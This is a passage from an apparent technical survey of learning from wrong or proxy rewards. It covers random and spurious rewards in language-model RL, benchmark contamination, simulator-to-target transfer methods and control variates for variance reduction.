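Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They proved an upper bound on the clipping correction that shrinks with the step size, and concluded that the correction is not a meaningful learning signal. They argue that clipping makes the policy less varied, which does not reliably improve accuracy. The bound alone doesn't rule out the explanation, because the rest of the random gradient averages to zero and even a small correction in a consistent direction could add up. Both sides agree that clipping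 concentrates the policy on what it already does. This could help only if the model's existing behavior is good, so a complete explanation must also account for that behavior.

### Test problems seen in pretraining

One possible habit is reciting answers from memory. MATH-500 was public long before Qwen2.5, so its problems may have been in the model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models only the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama-3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. This is strong evidence that Qwen was trained on MATH-500 problems.

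To find out whether spurious rewards work on unseen problems, Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a generator of arithmetic expressions such as sums and quotients of fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five steps of calculation, or 700 with ten, and tested it on 300 others. Exact answers were too rare to learn from, so the reward gave partial credit. For an answer $a$ and a correct value $b$, it was

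$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. Inverted rewards quickly destroyed the model's ability, as a negative Youden index predicts.

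Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500, but their experiment does not rule out other explanations. RandomCalculation is new to Qwen, but it is also a different kind of task from competition problems, and habits that help on those problems may not help on it. If so, random rewards would fail on RandomCalculation even if Qwen had never seen MATH-500.

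Shao and colleagues' results provide a cleaner comparison, because AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 are the same kind of competition, and the 2025 problems appeared after all their models had finished pretraining. Training with spurious rewards raised scores by about 10 points on the 2024 problems, but changed them by between −0.4 and +4.5 points on the 2025 problems, where correct rewards had a clear advantage. This evidence is suggestive, since each test has only 30 problems. It fits Wu and colleagues' finding that Qwen, given the first 60% of a problem's text, could complete the rest for some 2024 problems but no 2025 problems.

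In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the recall of memorized correct answers to layers 18 to 20 by copying internal activations from a version of the model trained on spurious rewards into the original. They could raise or lower the score on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in those layers. They found no such pattern in Llama. On LiveMathBench, spurious rewards brought only a small gain, and the same questions improved whether the reward was correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues attribute the gain to better formatting.

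Memorisation and clipping are compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues point out that memorised answers have high token probabilities, which are the ones that clipping allows to rise. For Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, training most likely made the model settle into a format that suits it and recite or work out answers it could already produce.

Contamination does not explain all the gains from random rewards. Chen and colleagues report such gains in Llama models and in QwQ, a larger reasoning model, which contradicts the earlier view that only Qwen models benefit.

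### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model. A model that is usually right gives few wrong answers for a coin flip to reinforce. This probably explains why random rewards don't make good models much worse, but it is less convincing as an explanation of any improvement, since a coin flip penalises correct answers as often as it rewards them.

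Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the model being trained from the effect of the responses it was trained on. They used two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo-2-7B. The earlier one came from the end of general pretraining, and the later one had been trained on another 5 billion tokens of more selective text, in a stage called mid-training. Each checkpoint answered a set of problems, and the researchers assigned random rewards to the answers. They then trained both checkpoints on each set of answers, with the same rewards. They ran each combination of checkpoint and answers 16 times for 500 updates and measured accuracy on newly generated word problems.

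| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Within each source, the two checkpoints learned from the same number of accidentally rewarded mistakes, yet the later one gained more. The quality of the sampled answers therefore cannot fully explain the difference. Something about the checkpoint itself affects how much it gains from the same updates.

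With the earlier checkpoint's answers, the run that reached 80% accounts for about 4.2 of the 4.5 points of average gain, and the other 15 runs gained almost nothing on average. With the later checkpoint's answers, no single run could account for the difference, so that comparison is more reliable.

Mao and colleagues then replaced the questions with random tokens and used random rewards to train a checkpoint from later in mid-training, running each version 32 times. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in the best run when the prompt kept an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, but every measurement stayed between 14.5% and 23% when the prompt contained only random tokens. With no problems to solve, the model cannot have learned from particular questions. It may have become more consistent at producing the kind of response that the instruction asks for, which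 would also fit the effect of irrelevant prompts on Qwen.

The problems were freshly generated, so leaked test answers cannot explain these gains. However, the later checkpoint had just begun training on text that included task-focused material, and may have been trained on many problems of the same type.

### Random rewards as a probe

Mao and colleagues use the effect to measure what a model could do with a little further training. If each reward is a coin flip independent of the question, the response and everything before it, the rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Any improvement must come from the model, the prompts and the training algorithm. Random rewards avoid the familiar problem that training a model on labelled examples to see what it knows may teach it the task.

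They applied this to checkpoints from throughout OLMo-2's training. After 34 billion tokens, neither correct nor random rewards raised accuracy by more than about half a point on average. At the end of general pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points and random rewards only 4.3. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points. A checkpoint's starting accuracy was a poor guide to how much it could improve. Two checkpoints that started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

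Random rewards are an unreliable test of whether an ability is within a model's reach. The largest average gain, 26.8 points, came from four of eight runs, which ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain, and it exceeded 10 points at only three of them. A gain shows that the ability was within reach, but the lack of one may be bad luck. Training with random rewards also still requires target data, because finding the good runs requires correct answers.

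### What success says about the reward

On the hopper task, a reward and its exact opposite both produced policies that stayed upright. The two rewards cannot both rank outcomes correctly, so a good policy is not evidence that its reward was right. It shows that the data or the starting model made good behaviour easy to find, and that the reward did not drive the policy away from it in that run.

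Running random rewards as a control makes it possible to measure a reward's contribution, which is its improvement over a random reward in the same setup. Correct rewards improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 29.1 points on MATH-500, but only 7.7 of those points are beyond what random rewards achieve. On RandomCalculation, almost the whole gain depends on correct rewards.

Success under a wrong reward also depends on conditions that developers may change without noticing. Negating the reward did no harm when the hopper's falls were deleted from the recordings, but inverting the reward ruined Qwen's arithmetic. More varied recordings or a different base model can make training fail with the same reward. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods that train on very weak signals. One uses the model's own majority answers to the test questions, and the other uses a single labelled example. Both worked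 well on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, failed on the others.

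## Training on the simulator first and transferring to the target

Developers can first train a policy in a simulator, where mistakes do no harm, and then continue training on a small amount of target data. How much target data this saves depends on what they transfer and how much the two environments differ. The methods with guarantees all assume something about the mismatch beforehand. At least in simple tasks, some such assumption is necessary because no learner can safely work out the mismatch for itself.

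### What a wrong reward contaminates

*Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Sun, 2025) lists policy networks, value functions, environment models and past experience as knowledge that can transfer. A wrong reward damages some of these much more than others.

| Item | Effect of a wrong reward | Effect of wrong dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | Preference for the wrong actions | Reliance on outcomes that rarely happen in the target |
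| Value function | Every value adds up wrong rewards | Every value averages over the wrong futures |
| Dynamics model | None directly, but the data may miss important states | Wrong predictions |
| Recorded transitions | Wrong labels, replaceable if the target reward has a formula | Next states that the target would rarely produce |

A dynamics model learns only from states, actions and next states, so negating every reward in its training data would not change the model. However, the reward still influences which data the agent collects. A hopper trained in a simulator on the negated reward falls over immediately, and a model built from its experience would predict falls well but hopping badly.

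The proxy's influence is hardest to remove from policy weights. They may contain useful skills, such as recognising a cup, but these are mixed with preferences learned from the proxy. A trained policy also explores very little. In the three-action example, suppose training on the inverted proxy leaves a 99% probability of choosing action 3. The policy then chooses action 1 less than once in 200 target trials on average, because the proxy also ranks it below action 2. REINFORCE can learn that action 1 is better only when the policy tries it.

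A value function is just as contaminated, but developers can treat its numbers as limits instead of estimates.

### Simulator values as upper bounds

Cutler, Walsh and How (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators*, use simulator values to rule out actions before anyone tries them in the target. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the best return obtainable after taking action $a$ in state $s$. They assume that for some known allowance $b$,

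$$Q_{\text{target}}(s,a) \le Q_{\text{sim}}(s,a) + b$$

for every state and action. The simulator may overrate an action by any amount, but it may not underrate one by more than $b$. With one simulator and a one-step task, the method works as follows:

1. Learn in the simulator until its best action is clear.
2. Move to the target and give each action an upper bound, its simulator value plus $b$.
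3. Try the action with the highest bound enough times to measure its reward, and replace the bound with the measurement.
4. Stop when the highest number belongs to an action that has already had its trials.

The table applies this to the three actions, with a fairly accurate simulator and with the inverted proxy.

| Action | Target reward | Simulator value | Bound, b = 0.1 | Inverted proxy | Bound, b = 2 |
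|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

With the accurate simulator, the learner tries action 1 and measures a reward of 1.0. The other two actions can yield at most 0.8 and 0.15, so it never has to try them.

The inverted proxy underrates action 1 by 2, so $b$ must be at least 2. The learner then tries actions 3, 2 and 1 in that order. It finds the best action, but the proxy ranks the worst action first and rules none out. If $b$ stayed at 0.1, the bounds would be −0.9, −0.5 and 0.1, so the learner would try action 3, measure 0 and stop at the worst action.

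The biased proxy adds 1.2 to the reward for action 3 but doesn't underrate any action, so $b=0.1$ is a valid allowance and the bounds are 1.1, 0.7 and 1.3. The learner tries action 3, finds that its reward is zero, moves on to action 1 and excludes action 2. The false reward would ruin a policy trained on the proxy alone, but here it adds only one round of target trials. The harm could be greater for a language model, which might have thousands of overrated responses to try.

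The full method also returns to the simulator when the simulator's best action fails in the target. The learner copies the target measurements into its simulator model and looks for a new candidate there. Cutler and colleagues tested this on a task with two simulators and five actions, where each action needed 20 trials. Neither of the top two actions in the more accurate simulator was the best in the target. The method used 60 target trials, compared with 80 for one-way transfer and 100 for learning without a simulator.

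They then had a small remote-controlled car learn to drive fast laps. One simulator assumed that the car followed its path perfectly, and a better one included wheel slip. In the simpler version of the task, the learner chose one of 125 combinations of turning radius and speeds. Both transfer methods found the best combination within 60 trials on the real car, whereas trying each combination twice would have taken 250. When the learner could choose a new radius and speed for every segment of the track, going back to the simulators used 35% fewer real samples than one-way transfer. These are averages of only three runs.

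The car experiment fits the one-sided assumption because a simulator that ignores skidding makes aggressive driving look better than it is, so its errors are mostly overestimates. The reward was the same everywhere, the negative of the time taken, so the experiment is evidence about wrong physics, not wrong rewards.

### Why the learner cannot find the allowance by itself

Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, proved that no method can start with the simulator's data, detect when they are misleading and then ignore them without some loss of performance. They studied bandits, one-step tasks in which a learner chooses among the same few actions for $T$ rounds. The learner begins with auxiliary rewards for each action, whose averages may differ from the target's by an unknown amount. Their benchmark is UCB, a standard method that ignores the auxiliary data and always picks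 the action with the highest plausible reward.

The proof compares two tasks with identical auxiliary data, in which action 1 looks slightly better than action 2. The data are right in the first task and wrong in the second, where action 2 is slightly better. To benefit from the data in the first task, the learner has to try action 2 less often than UCB would. But trying action 2 is the only way to discover that the data are wrong, so in the second task the learner keeps choosing action 1 and loses a little reward in almost every round.

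For example, if the gap between the two actions is $T^{-1/4}$ when the data are right, UCB's total loss grows as $T^{1/4}\log T$. Any learner that improves on this by some power of $T$ has a loss that grows at least as fast as $T^{3/4}$ in some task where the data are wrong, while UCB doesn't lose much more than $\sqrt{T}$ in any task. More auxiliary data would not help, because the result holds even if the learner knows the auxiliary averages exactly.

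Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025), in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, proved a similar result for learners that must identify the best action from as few samples as possible. One of their examples is a clinical trial that could reuse results from earlier trials with different patients.

Despite these theorems, a developer who is fairly sure that a simulator is good may reasonably use it and accept a larger loss if it turns out to be bad. But no learning algorithm alone can provide the benefit without the risk, because measuring the simulator's bias requires target trials of the same actions, which the simulator was supposed to save.

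With a known limit $b$ on the bias, the auxiliary data become useful again. Cheung and Lyu calculate two upper bounds for each action, one from target data alone and one from all the data plus a correction for the largest possible bias, and use the lower one. Let $r$ be an action's average target reward, $\hat r$ its average proxy reward and $\Delta$ its gap to the best action in the target. In their guarantee, each auxiliary sample of an inferior action replaces

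$$\max\left(1 - \frac{b + \hat r - r}{\Delta},\; 0\right)^2$$

target trials. With the accurate simulator and $b=0.1$, this comes to 0.25 for action 2 and 0.72 for action 3. Action 2 benefits less because it is closer to the best action, so the same bias matters more. With the inverted proxy and $b=2$ for every action, both numbers are zero, and the method does about as well as UCB.

### Successor features

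Reward mismatch is easier to handle if the two environments share the same dynamics, because old experience then remains accurate and only its labels are wrong. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, store that experience in a form that doesn't depend on any one reward. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features of each transition:

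$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^\top w$$

The features $\phi$ might be the distance a robot moved and the energy it used, and the weights $w$ express how much each one matters. The return is then a weighted sum too:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w, \qquad \psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi_t\right]$$

where $\phi_t$ are the features of the transition at step $t$. The successor features $\psi^\pi$ are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy will collect. They depend on the dynamics and the policy, but not on $w$.

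Suppose a fast policy covers 10 metres and uses 4 units of energy, while a gentle one covers 6 metres and uses 1 unit. Under a proxy that rewards only distance, with weights (1, 0), the fast policy scores higher, 10 to 6. If the target reward also subtracts 2 for each unit of energy, its weights are (1, −2) and the returns become 2 for the fast policy and 4 for the gentle one, so the gentle policy is better. We can compute these new returns without running either policy again.

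The target weights come from ordinary regression on transitions that have target labels. With ten features and noise-free labels, ten suitable transitions are enough. This is far less target data than learning a policy from scratch requires, but the method works only if the features can express the target reward. If the target reward penalises scratches on a glass and no feature records scratches, no set of weights will give the correct reward.

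With several old policies available, Barreto and colleagues choose the action with the highest value under any of them, and make a new choice at every step. They proved that the resulting policy is at least as good as each old one, apart from approximation errors. If the old policies are optimal for tasks with weights $w_j$, the loss on a new task with weights $w$ is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\right)$$

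where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the feature vector and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the estimated values. This resembles the reward-error bound $2e/(1-\gamma)$, since $\phi_{\max}\lVert w-w_j\rVert$ limits how far the two rewards can differ. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, work directly with the largest difference between two tasks' rewards.

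For an inverted proxy, $w_j = -w$ and the distance is $2\lVert w\rVert$. The bound is then larger than the gap between the best and worst possible returns, so it guarantees nothing. Regression would still recover the correct weights and evaluate the old policies correctly, but every old policy was trained on the wrong reward, so even the best of them may be poor.

Successor features did well in tests where the old tasks were varied. One test used four rooms with objects to collect or avoid, and the rewards for the objects changed 250 times. Successor features earned more than twice the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies, which earned about twice that of ordinary Q-learning. In another test, a simulated arm trained to reach four locations also improved at reaching eight others.

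Stored successor features become wrong when the dynamics change. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that successor features depend on the sequence of states, which the policy and the dynamics determine. The slippery floor that shortens a robot's steps therefore also makes its successor features wrong.

### How DARC corrects the dynamics

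DARC (Domain Adaptation with Rewards from Classifiers) is the method that Eysenbach and colleagues developed for the opposite case, in which the reward is right and the dynamics are wrong. *A Conservative Approach for Few-Shot Transfer in Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2023) summarises the derivation. It begins with an ideal distribution over trajectories, which follows the target dynamics and favours high rewards exponentially:

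$$p(\tau) \propto \mu_0(s_0) \prod_t P_{\text{target}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\, \exp\left(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right)$$

The policy in the simulator produces its own distribution $q(\tau)$, which follows the simulator's dynamics. Making $q$ as close as possible to $p$, as measured by the KL divergence from $q$ to $p$, amounts to maximising the usual reward plus a bonus for varied actions and a correction for each transition:

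$$\Delta r(s,a,s') = \log P_{\text{target}}(s' \mid s,a) - \log P_{\text{sim}}(s' \mid s,a)$$

For example, a car might take a tight corner cleanly 80% of the time in the simulator but only 20% of the time in reality. A clean turn in the simulator then gets a correction of $\ln(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$, and a skid gets +1.39. Because 80% of the simulated turns are clean, the average correction is −0.83. The average is never positive, so the policy learns to avoid situations where the simulator is unrealistic.

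Nobody knows the two probabilities, so DARC trains two classifiers to tell simulator data from target data. One sees the state, action and next state, and the other sees only the state and action. By Bayes' rule, the correction is the difference between their log-odds that the data came from the target:

$$\Delta r = \log\frac{p(\text{target}\mid s,a,s')}{p(\text{sim}\mid s,a,s')} - \log\frac{p(\text{target}\mid s,a)}{p(\text{sim}\mid s,a)}$$

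Subtracting the second term matters because the two datasets may contain different states. Without it, the policy would be penalized for visiting any state that happened to be rare in the target data.

The derivation uses a single reward $r$ for both environments, so correcting the dynamics does not fix a misspecified proxy. It can even lead to a worse outcome, because the inaccurate physics might have caused a bad plan to fail.

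Even when the reward is right, a policy trained with DARC's correction also usually performs worse in the target than in the simulator. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024) points out that DARC makes the policy's trajectories in the simulator resemble the best target trajectories, but the same policy produces different trajectories under the target's dynamics. The paper therefore treats the simulator trajectories as demonstrations and trains a new policy to reproduce them in the target.

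### Aligning value estimates one step at a time

*One-Step Bellman Alignment Enables Provably Efficient Transfer in Online RL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows for errors in both the simulator's reward and its dynamics. Q-learning and related methods fit each action's value to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Simply pooling these one-step estimates from the simulator with those from the target creates a bias, because the simulator's estimates depend on its own future values and transition probabilities.

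They replace the simulator's estimate with

$$y = r_{\text{sim}} + \gamma\,\frac{P_{\text{target}}(s' \mid s,a)}{P_{\text{sim}}(s' \mid s,a)}\,V_{\text{target}}(s')$$

where $V_{\text{target}}(s')$ is the current estimate of the next state's value in the target. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.8 in the simulator and 0.4 in the target, and otherwise to a state worth nothing. The action itself earns 1.0 in the simulator and 0.7 in the target, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The correct value is $0.7 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.3$. Using the simulator's transitions as they are gives $1.0 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8.2$. With the ratio, successes count half as much and failures three times as much, which gives $1.0 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$.

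The remaining error of 0.3 equals the difference between the two rewards. In general, re-weighting reduces the mismatch to this one-step difference, which doesn't change when the value estimates do. The method therefore fits a baseline to the plentiful simulator data and then uses target data to learn a correction.

This saves target data only if the reward difference is simpler to learn than the target task. A constant bonus from a faulty sensor is simple. For the inverted proxy, the difference is −2 times the proxy, so only one number has to be learned if the developers allow multiples of the proxy as corrections. Otherwise, the difference is as complicated as the target reward itself.

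The method also needs the probability ratios, or good estimates of them. Every transition that can happen in the target must also be possible in the simulator, because no ratio can make up for a transition that never occurs there.

### Side information about the dynamics

Awad, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information*, assume that the reward is the same in the simulator and the target, and that developers know something about how the dynamics differ. The usual cautious approach is to plan for the worst case among all dynamics within some distance of the simulator's. If the simulator is far from reality, that set has to be very large, and the resulting policy is too conservative to perform well.

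They instead estimate the target dynamics from a small number of target transitions and plan for a smaller set around the estimate. The estimate is the distribution of next states that best fits the observations while satisfying a constraint that links it to the simulator. The constraint can limit:

- the overall distance between the two distributions
- the difference in an average, such as velocity
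- the ratio between the two probabilities of any next state
- the number of physical parameters that differ, for example when only the payload has changed

For instance, a grip might succeed in 90% of simulated attempts and two of four real ones. The real attempts alone suggest a rate of 50%, but four attempts are very weak evidence. If engineers assume that the true rate is within 20 percentage points of the simulator's, their best estimate is 70%. If the assumption is wrong and the true rate is 50%, their estimate can never fall below 70%, however many real attempts they add. Such side information is outside knowledge, like Cutler and colleagues' allowance, and it fails in a similar way when it is false.

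In tests on standard control tasks, policies from this method did better in the target than those from existing methods, both with and without worst-case planning. None of this corrects a wrong reward, because every step uses the shared reward to compare policies.

### Inferring the reward from an expert

Sometimes developers have no reward function, only recordings of an expert in a controlled environment, such as a driver on a test track. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the expert's choices. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to use that reward in an environment with different dynamics, such as city streets. The discount factor and the penalty for departing from a reference policy may also differ.

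Methods that infer the reward from an expert's behavior assume that the true reward is the same in the simulator and the target, and that the expert is "soft-optimal", meaning that the probability of choosing an action grows exponentially with its value. If an expert with no prior preference picks one action 73% of the time and the alternative 27%, the first must be worth about 1 unit more, since $\ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$. Any habit or systematic mistake therefore becomes part of the inferred reward, making it another biased proxy.

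Even a perfect expert's behaviour can be explained by many rewards, and these can favour different policies once the dynamics change, as we would expect from Skalse and colleagues' results on next-state rewards. Hao and colleagues choose one reward by fixing the average reward of a reference policy in each state. For instance, developers might declare that doing nothing earns zero. This choice doesn't affect how well the reward explains the expert's behaviour, but it can change which policy is best in the new environment, so developers need to justify it with information from outside the recordings.

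With the reward fixed in this way, developers can estimate it first and then plan with it in the target. Hao and colleagues show that solving the equations for both environments together is less sensitive to errors in the source estimate, and a simulation of sepsis treatment supported this finding. The two approaches give the same answer with unlimited data, so the joint one reduces estimation error but cannot correct a wrong assumption about the expert.

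### Training in an environment that a language model simulates

For software agents, the simulator can be a language model. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built DreamGym, in which one language model simulates a website or a household while another learns to act in it. They trained the simulator, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on recorded transitions from the real environments. Given the task, the history, the agent's action and some similar past examples, the simulator reasons about what would happen and writes a short description of the next state.

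The same model provides the reward, which is 1 at the end if the model judges that the agent has completed the task and 0 otherwise. It also generates new tasks, favouring variations of those the agent completes only some of the time. Its training objective covered the reasoning and the next state but had no separate term for the reward. DreamGym therefore has both possible mismatches, and nobody supplied a limit on either.

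Chen and colleagues trained three small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and tested them in the real environments: WebShop (online shopping), ALFWorld (household tasks) and WebArena-Lite (realistic websites). The table shows success rates averaged across the three models, calculated from each model's published results. The models in every row except the first were trained with GRPO.

| Training | Real transitions for the agent | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
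|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded behaviour | 20,000 | 33.3% | 67.2% | 6.3% |
| Real environment | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

On WebShop, training entirely in DreamGym's simulated environment worked about as well as training on 80,000 real transitions. On ALFWorld, it scored 5.5 points lower than real training and slightly lower than plain imitation. The relative gain was largest on WebArena-Lite, but real training hardly works there, partly because the websites are hard to reset between attempts, and agents trained with DreamGym still failed almost nine tasks in ten.

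The zero in the third row covers only the agent's own practice. The simulating model had already learned from real recordings, though it didn't need many. On WebShop, agents passed 50% with a simulating model trained on 10,000 recorded transitions.

Training in DreamGym and then on 5,000 real transitions gave the best results on WebShop and ALFWorld, though the advantage was less consistent with PPO than with GRPO. Across both algorithms, this combination scored below full training on real data in 3 of 12 comparisons on these two benchmarks, by at most 1.2 points. On WebArena-Lite with GRPO, the real-data stage did not improve results.

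The simulating model's rewards must have been at least roughly right, because the agents succeeded in the real environments. It is less clear how often the rewards were wrong. GPT-4o graded 100 simulated trajectories for consistency, diversity, informativeness and factual errors, but these grades don't measure whether the rewards were correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the simulating model's reasoning, success fell from 63.9% to 55.8% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena-Lite. Removing the reasoning affects both the predicted states and the rewards, so this result doesn't show which caused the drop. Replacing only the rewards with the benchmarks' own checks, on tasks that have them, would separate the two effects.

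## Using auxiliary data only to reduce variance

Unlike the transfer methods, a control variate needs no assumption about how wrong the proxy can be, because the target reward remains the only objective. The auxiliary data only help to estimate how much chance raised or lowered the rewards in the target samples, so that developers can correct for it.

Suppose ten target episodes earn an unusually high average score because they happened to start in easy positions. We can run the same ten starts in the simulator. If they score well above the simulator's long-run average, the target average is probably too high and we should lower it. The simulator's scores don't have to be realistic. A simulator that gives easy starts unusually low scores is just as informative if we know it does this, because we can then lower the target average when the simulator's scores are low.

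### The control variate

Let $X$ be a quantity we want to average over target samples, such as the return of one episode. Let $Y$ be the same quantity from a paired proxy sample, and let $\mu_Y$ be the proxy's average, which we know from plentiful cheap data. We replace each $X$ with

$$Z = X + c\,(Y - \mu_Y)$$

The bracket averages zero, so $\mathbb{E}[Z] = \mathbb{E}[X]$ for any fixed number $c$. The estimate therefore stays unbiased however far $\mu_Y$ is from the target's average. Its variance is

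$$\text{Var}(Z) = \text{Var}(X) + 2c\,\text{Cov}(X,Y) + c^2\,\text{Var}(Y)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives the best coefficient and the variance that remains:

$$c^* = -\frac{\text{Cov}(X,Y)}{\text{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \text{Var}(Z) = (1-\rho^2)\,\text{Var}(X)$$

Here $\rho$ without a superscript is the correlation between $X$ and $Y$, not one of the error rates $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$. Its sign affects only the sign of $c^*$, because the variance formula squares $\rho$. A correlation of either −0.8 or +0.8 reduces the variance to $1-0.64 = 0.36$ of its original value.

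| Correlation, positive or negative | Variance left | Equivalent increase in target data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.3 times |
| 0.8 | 36% | 2.8 times |
| 0.95 | 10% | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 2% | 50 times |

The method works with a rough value of $c$, because any value between zero and $2c^*$ reduces the variance. A value of the wrong sign increases it. For example, using $-c^*$ multiplies the variance by $1+3\rho^2$, which is almost 3 when the correlation is 0.8.

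The three kinds of faulty proxy rank differently here than as training rewards. Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability among the three actions with target rewards of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.0, and we pair each target reward with the proxy reward for the same action.

| Proxy | Correlation | Best c | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy (standard deviation 1) | 0.38 | −0.14 | 86% |
| Biased (1.2 added to action 3) | −0.43 | 0.71 | 81% |
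| Inverted | −1 | 1 | 0% |

The inverted proxy removes all the variance. If the policy chooses action 1, the corrected reward is $1.0 + (-1.0 + 0.533) = 0.533$, and if it chooses action 3, it is $0 + (0 + 0.533) = 0.533$. Both equal the policy's true average reward. The noisy proxy reduces variance the least, although it does the least harm as a training reward.

The correlation also depends on the policy. Once the policy stops choosing action 3, the biased proxy equals the target reward on every action the policy still takes, so their correlation rises to 1.

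### Estimating the proxy's average and the coefficient

In practice we have to estimate both $\mu_Y$ and $c$. Suppose there are $n$ pairs and $N$ further proxy samples for estimating the average. If we allow for the error in that average when choosing $c$, the variance factor becomes

$$1 - \rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}$$

With a correlation of −0.8 and 100 times as many proxy samples as pairs, the variance is 0.366 times what it would be with the pairs alone. The limit with unlimited proxy samples is 0.36, so adding more beyond about 100 times reduces the variance very little. The ratio is 0.42 with 10 times as many proxy samples as pairs and 0.68 with equal numbers.

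Estimating $c$ matters more when there are few pairs. An estimate from the same samples that it then corrects makes the result slightly biased in general, because $c$ is no longer independent of the bracket it multiplies. This bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and we can avoid it by estimating $c$ from earlier samples. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, worked out the exact distribution of the estimate when $X$ and $Y$ are jointly normal. In that case it remains unbiased, but its variance increases. Averaging their formula over possible samples gives a factor of

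$$1-\rho^2 + \frac{n}{n+N}\,\rho^2 + \frac{N}{n+N}\cdot\frac{1-\rho^2}{n-3}$$

for more than three pairs. The last term is the cost of estimating $c$. With a correlation of −0.8 and $N=100n$, the factor is 0.37 for 100 pairs, 0.42 for 10 pairs and 0.54 for 5.

A weakly correlated proxy can therefore make the estimate worse. The formula implies that the correction helps only if $\rho^2 > 1/(n-2)$, whatever $N$ is. With ten pairs, the correlation has to exceed 0.35 in absolute value, and an uncorrelated proxy would increase the variance by about 14%.

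### Small tasks with a table of values

Khairy and Balaprakash apply control variates to tasks small enough to store a separate value estimate for every state and action. For each target episode, they recompute the rewards along the same states and actions with the simulator's formula, which gives a pair of returns. They then run many simulator episodes from the same state and action to estimate the simulator's average return. The policy usually takes the action with the highest corrected value estimate and occasionally tries a random one.

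The first theorem shows that the number of target episodes sufficient to estimate a value to a given accuracy is proportional to $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. The second gives a lower bound on the probability of identifying the best action. For two actions whose values differ by 1, each estimated with variance 1, a correlation of 0.8 raises that bound from 33% to 58%. Both bounds are loose, and the first is below the 50% that a coin flip would achieve.

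Their pairing can bias the estimate when the simulator's dynamics differ from the target environment's. The recomputed returns follow paths from the target environment, whereas the simulator's average comes from its own paths. Unless the dynamics match, the two generally have different averages, so the correction doesn't average zero.

Their experiments suggest that the bias can be small enough to tolerate. They generated random tasks with 200 states and 8 actions, and made a low-fidelity simulator of each by adding random noise to its transition probabilities and rewards. Averaged over 36 runs, the algorithm's policies after 10,000 target episodes were better with the control variate than without it. The advantage grew with the number of simulator samples and shrank as the simulator became noisier, disappearing with the noisiest one. That simulator's rewards were wrong by 1.03 on average,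 compared with 0.23 for the most accurate simulator.

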